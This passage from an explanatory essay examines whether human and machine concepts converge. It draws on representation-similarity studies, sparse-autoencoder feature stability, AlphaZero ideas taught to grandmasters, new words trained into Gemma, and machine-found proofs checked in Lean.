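*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also requires the two networks to agree on how similar the neighbours are. Agreement fell substantially as this requirement became stricter, although 123 of the 204 pairs still did better than chance on one measure at a very strict setting.

The low scores may be partly due to the captions. Someone might caption a photograph "A dog on a beach" or "Our first day in Cornwall", and a language model will represent these quite differently. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) argues that studies of vision and language usually leave this noise uncorrected, so a low score may reflect the caption as much as the network. The objection is reasonable, but caption noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. When Koepke and colleagues used longer captions, agreement rose at first but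 stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures, vision and language models reached only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two good vision models.

### Human and machine categories

Concepts shared by two networks would be of limited use to a translator if people didn't share them too. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people had sorted 1,049 items into 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The researchers used a standard program to group each model's embeddings, then scored how well the groups matched the human categories, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match. The models typically scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, a fairly small model from 2018, scored 0.60, higher than some models a hundred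 times its size.

The models did worse on typicality. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If a model represents birds in the same way, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT, where 1 would mean that both ranked the items in the same order. A translator could use a model's groups to find roughly what people mean by "bird", but shouldn't assume that the items nearest to the word are the ones people consider most typical.

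These correlations may underestimate how well the models capture typicality, because the distance between two words is only one measure of it. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) instead tested whether Italian models assigned a higher probability to a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y" when X was an example that came readily to people. They did so more reliably when one of the two examples being compared was much more familiar than the other. This is some evidence of human-like structure, although a common word can make almost any sentence more probable.

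Both studies start from human categories, so they can't discover categories that people don't use. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) looked for a network's own categories. They trained a small program to tell named entities, such as people, places and dates, from other phrases by sorting the entities into up to 32 groups, without specifying what the groups should be. With embeddings from the model ELMo, the program put people in separate groups. With BERT's, it grouped people with countries and nationalities. With both, it separated numbers up to about seven from larger ones and put the small numbers with words like "third".

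These groupings are odd but easy to understand. A translator who assumed that BERT's group for people meant "person" would have been wrong about Spain, but could have found the mistake by looking through the group's members. This check works only if people can recognise what the members have in common.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A category is a group of points, but a network may also represent a concept as a direction in its space. It might, for instance, move a point one way for anything blue and another way for anything square. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that searches for such directions, which researchers call features. It rebuilds each embedding x from a long list of directions dᵢ, using as few of them as it can:

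x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point, and each f measures how strongly a feature is present. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one input. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and try to describe what those texts share.

The features depend on how many the researcher asks for, so we can't assume they are the network's own units, which would make an excellent dictionary of its concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features can use one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two of them to describe a blue square. An autoencoder with nine can use one for each combination, such as "blue square". The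 penalty favours the second list, although the network is the same. In a real language model, Leask and colleagues found a feature for Einstein that a second autoencoder broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

The features also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting numbers. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other run pointed within about 45 degrees of it, which is close in a space with so many dimensions. For the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of about 131,000 features were shared. For a much smaller model, 42 percent were. Many features that appeared in only one run were still easy to describe.

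Shorter lists of features are more reproducible between training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3 percent of features matched between runs when each autoencoder had only 15. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, a small language model, with about 16,000 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most features appeared in either nearly all the runs or almost none. Removing the stable features hurt the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often represented word fragments or punctuation.

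Together, the unstable features from one run covered roughly the same part of the space as those from another, so they weren't simply noise. But each run divided that part along different directions, much as Alice and Bob did with the gear's speed and temperature. A translator could reasonably start with the stable features and treat the unstable ones as evidence that the network represents something in that part of the space, without assuming that any one of them is a concept.

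A feature that is easy to describe may not be one the network uses. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the autoencoder instead, and its interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. They also built artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 percent of these features, while reproducing about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

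*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) converts the embeddings of four language models into a common space and trains one autoencoder for all of them. When two models were given the same text, about 24 of the 32 strongest features were the same. This was also true for a fifth model that was not used to train the autoencoder. One of the features responded to nationalities in each model. The conversion to a common space may have created some of this agreement, but a translator who had worked out what a feature means in one model could probably reuse much of that work in another.

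### Similar arrangements of different concepts

Even a perfect neighbour score wouldn't prove that two networks have the same concepts because, as in the quus problem, different rules can agree on every case tested. Suppose one network arranges a mouse, a rabbit, a dog, a horse and an elephant by weight, and another arranges them by lifespan. Both could produce the same order and the same neighbours. They would place a tortoise differently, since it is light but lives a long time, but the difference would go unnoticed unless the test included a tortoise.

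Adding more animals helps with that, but it doesn't solve Quine's rabbit problem, because one network could arrange undetached rabbit parts just as another arranges whole rabbits. A translator could still use the match to find the right pictures, which may be all a search engine needs. But the score is an average, so it can be high even if the networks disagree about a rare case, such as the perfect picture in the SmartVault.

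### Networks trained on molecules

These language models learned from what people wrote, so they may have picked up human categories from the text instead of finding them in the world. Images are only slightly more independent, because people choose what to photograph and most cameras record red, green and blue, roughly the colours human eyes respond to. Huh and colleagues found that colours had a similar arrangement in language models, in statistics from photographs and in human perception, but human eyesight influenced all three. They also acknowledged that researchers often try to build systems that think like people. These influences seriously weaken the evidence for convergence, since a network trained by aliens would have none of them.

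Molecules offer a better test. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some took molecules as strings of letters, in which ethanol is "CCO", while others took the position of every atom in three dimensions. These two kinds of model represented small molecules more similarly than vision and language models had represented pictures. The similarity was stronger still between models given a protein's sequence and models given its shape.

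The models that predicted the energy of materials most accurately also had the representations most similar to the best model's, even when their designs differed. This suggests that the task itself favours certain representations. Training data mattered more than design. Two models of nearly the same design, one trained on small molecules and the other on materials, had very different representations. For a translator, knowing what a machine learned from may therefore be more useful than knowing how it was built.

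The agreement became misleading when models trained on materials had to represent unfamiliar molecules. Nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information, and their errors were larger. By some measures, these representations were more alike than those of familiar materials. Two people who have never studied chemistry may likewise agree that all white powders look the same. High agreement is therefore evidence of shared knowledge only if the networks also predict well.

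These results are probably the best evidence so far that networks can converge without copying human descriptions of the world. But people had already divided up much of that world for the models. The models received molecules as lists of atoms, each labelled with its element, and many learned from energies that physicists had calculated with their own theories. Like AIXI-atomic, they began with atoms, so they didn't have to discover them. A stricter test would give networks only raw measurements, such as how samples absorb light or respond to heat, and check whether they came to represent atoms.

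## Machine discoveries that people have tried to learn: chess ideas and proofs

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. It became stronger than any human player without training on human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network. This is decent evidence that different minds converge on the same concepts, at least when they play the same game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

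### Finding ideas in AlphaZero's network

Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and picks the one it rates highest. Schut and colleagues assumed that it often prefers a continuation because of some concept, such as more active pieces, and that the concept corresponds to a direction in the network. A direction is a list of weights, v. Multiplying it item by item with a position's embedding, z, and adding up the results gives the position a score. For each concept, they searched for the simplest set of weights that gave the chosen continuation at least as high a score as the rejected ones at every step:

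minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the positions after t moves of the chosen continuation and a rejected one, respectively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are (2, 5, 1) and (2, 3, 4). The weights (0, 1, 0) qualify because they give scores of 5 and 3, but (0, 0, 1) doesn't because it gives 1 and 4. The printed formula also allows all-zero weights, so a working version has to require some minimum difference between the scores. If AlphaZero chose a continuation to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

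To find ideas that AlphaZero had acquired late in its training, the researchers used only positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. This still produced many candidates that were already familiar or applied to a single position, so the researchers added two filters.

The first filter was teachability. For the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, then compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

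The second filter tested for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activations for AlphaZero's positions varied in 8,269 independent directions, and those for the human positions varied in 7,857. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions could reproduce it more accurately than an equal number of human directions. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

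The novelty filter is a reasonable first check, but it only compares games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea well but rarely get to use it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

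In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

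In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster called this "not natural". The same grandmaster solved none of the concept's first four puzzles but two of the four new ones.

Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They loosely describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve the position of one's own pieces. The players therefore had to learn it from a few examples, as a child learns "dog", but without a word for it.

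All four players did better on the new puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls had been equally likely, eight or more of the ten changes would have been rises about 5 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues put the average gain at 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because changes in whole puzzles with this pattern of rises and falls give at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but the estimate of its exact size is unreliable.

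It is less clear what the players learned. AlphaZero's solutions showed them that the answer was often a surprising move, so a player who learned only to distrust the obvious move might also have improved. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that top players look for surprising moves anyway. They could have tested this explanation by showing some players solutions to unrelated puzzles, much as they did with the student networks. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty.

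Some scores may understate what the players learned. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the new puzzles but then chose another, which counted as a failure. One grandmaster found the right move for a concept before the lesson but missed one afterwards. In the missed puzzle, AlphaZero was a pawn behind and advanced a pawn to gain space, but the grandmaster rejected this move because Black could try to hold on to the extra material.

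The result also applies only to concepts that another version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. The test did not cover the concepts that the first filter removed, and there may have been some among them that no person could have learned this way.

### New words for machine concepts

The chess players worked from puzzles, so they didn't need names for the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words for concepts that only one side has. They think familiar words are misleading. For example, OpenAI found a single unit in a network that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded people that the machine's category might differ from theirs.

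Hewitt and colleagues don't expect convergence to remove the need for new words, because they think the gap between human and machine concepts will widen as machines surpass people. This is plausible for concepts that people lack, but a machine could acquire many of those and still share all the concepts that people have.

A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as an embedding. To add a word, Hewitt and colleagues create one more embedding and train only that. The rest of the model is unchanged, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. Each training example has a request containing the new word, a reply that shows the concept the word names, and a reply that doesn't. For example, a request for a tiramisu recipe of at least 600 words comes with one recipe that is long enough and one that is too short.

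They first taught human concepts to Google's model Gemma. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including the right number, compared with 69 percent for ten random guesses. A new word for "varied" made Gemma's guesses much more diverse.

They also tried the reverse, training a new word to capture Gemma's own idea of a good reply. Gemma rated several of its replies to each request, and they trained the word on the difference between the highest and lowest rated. When asked for "extremely" good replies in this sense, Gemma wrote replies that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for a recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused. People can learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly, but they still have to read the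 replies to work out what the word means.

In a later paper, the researchers asked the model to explain its new words (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*). They trained words for seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and replies of a single sentence, and measured each word's effect as

(result with the new word − ordinary result) / (result in the training examples − ordinary result)

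Gemma's ordinary replies averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 22 would therefore score about 50 percent. The seven words averaged 92 percent.

Gemma had been given no definitions of these words, but it could often describe them. It wrote that the wrong-answer replies showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Hewitt and colleagues tested descriptions by substituting them for the new words in requests. Descriptions that another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire scored 83 percent on average, compared with 39 percent for the best single-word synonyms.

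One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never seen the new word. The two models, both from Google, evidently share a use of "lack" that is unfamiliar to English speakers. A person who saw "lack" in a list of synonyms would be unlikely to guess that it meant "brief", and might dismiss it as a mistake without the substitution test.

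People could already describe all seven concepts, so these results don't show that a model can explain a concept people lack. One word came closer to showing this. It refers to replies to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than its usual ones. The model produced such replies 67 percent of the time when the request used the word, compared with 28 percent when the request contained five examples instead. People can now use the word to ask for these replies, but that doesn't tell them what makes a reply probable.

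### A proof from a machine

In mathematics, machines have begun to make discoveries faster than people can absorb them. By late 2026 they had proved many long-standing conjectures, often in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed one of these conjectures in the late 2000s. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved it with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day of the run.

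The conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values stay between 0 and 1. PSI compares them to a dial wired to switches, and gives this example:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the change in f when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ changes f by 0.1, which gives 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only in the half of cases where x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.04 / 2 = 0.02. Let v be the variance of f, and let d be its degree, the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. According to the conjecture, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are.

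This matters for quantum computers because their chance of answering yes to a question about a string of bits is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree of at most twice the number of times they read the string. An ordinary computer can estimate this chance by repeatedly reading the most influential bit until the remaining bits have little effect. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer needs.

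Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had proved a special case in August 2026. They read the machine's proof, sent PSI comments and wrote a shorter exposition for other experts. Two days after PSI's announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he hadn't yet understood the proof and was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believed the proof because it had passed Lean's check and human experts had gone through it and understood it.

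### Checking, following and having the idea

Aaronson's two reasons involve different achievements, and a simpler theorem illustrates a third. The first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A computer can check a formal proof of this without anybody reading it. A student can follow the proof by seeing that n² plus the next odd number, 2n + 1, equals (n + 1)². Someone who pictures a square of dots growing by L-shaped borders, each with two more dots than the last, has the idea and could reconstruct the proof after forgetting its steps.

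Checking a proof requires the least from people. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement says what mathematicians meant, but a computer can check the steps. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second, without sleeping, would take about 200 days. Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no AI proof with a Lean certificate had yet been retracted, whereas several without one had failed.

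A proof can also look easy to follow but be wrong. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson called the proof "very approachable and clear" in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* before he had studied it carefully, but it turned out to contain an error.

Another machine proof was hard to follow even for a specialist. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many problems it is very hard to compute even slightly better approximations than current methods give. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages he received on the night of the release from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She complained that the paper cited earlier results without explaining why they applied, and that it relied on a strange new code,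 which she called "some alien craziness". She had to ask an AI model to piece together the paper's claims about one important component from different pages.

Moshkovitz gave a talk on the proof about three weeks later, according to Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), so specialists can evidently make progress on such a paper quickly. But her first reaction to the code was that there might be a proof that uses a more natural code. A mathematician can accept every step of an argument and still feel that it doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

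Grasping the idea may take much longer. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves", which he thinks will probably take years. Some difficult theorems have proofs that are much easier to understand. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimated that Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, another problem about functions of bits, was at least hundreds of thousands of times harder to find than to grasp completely. A machine could presumably find proofs like Huang's too, but a proof checker doesn't favor them over correct proofs that are harder to understand.

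The exposition by Blanc and his colleagues is good evidence that they followed the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. They probably also acquired much of the idea, since it is hard to shorten an argument without knowing which parts matter. They had the advantage of having just worked on a special case, and the machine's proof built on ideas from human mathematicians, including Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer.

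### A shared board and a test of success

Chess players and AlphaZero use the same pieces, board positions and rules, so AlphaZero's moves could illustrate an idea without anyone having to work out what the moves referred to. Proofs in Lean are similar, because they have to define every new object in terms of earlier ones. Even if Moshkovitz found a code bizarre, she could look up its exact definition. Gemma's new words have no such definitions, so a synonym like "lack" can surprise people.

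Each case also had a test that didn't require the learner to understand the concept first. The players could compare their moves with AlphaZero's, Lean could check a proof, and researchers could count the sentences in a reply. These tests serve as the sensing in Juba and Sudan's theory, but they measure success at a task, which players can achieve with different ideas in mind. Two grandmasters could both move the bishop to g5, one to weaken the pawns around the king and the other just to provoke a reaction. A position where provoking Black doesn't weaken those pawns would show the difference, and a teacher could easily set one up and see which move AlphaZero plays.

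The owners of the SmartVault can't do the same. If the predictor relies on a concept that they lack, there may be no agreed equivalent of a chessboard on which to show examples of it. They also can't check a reporter's answer about a theft that nobody can detect.
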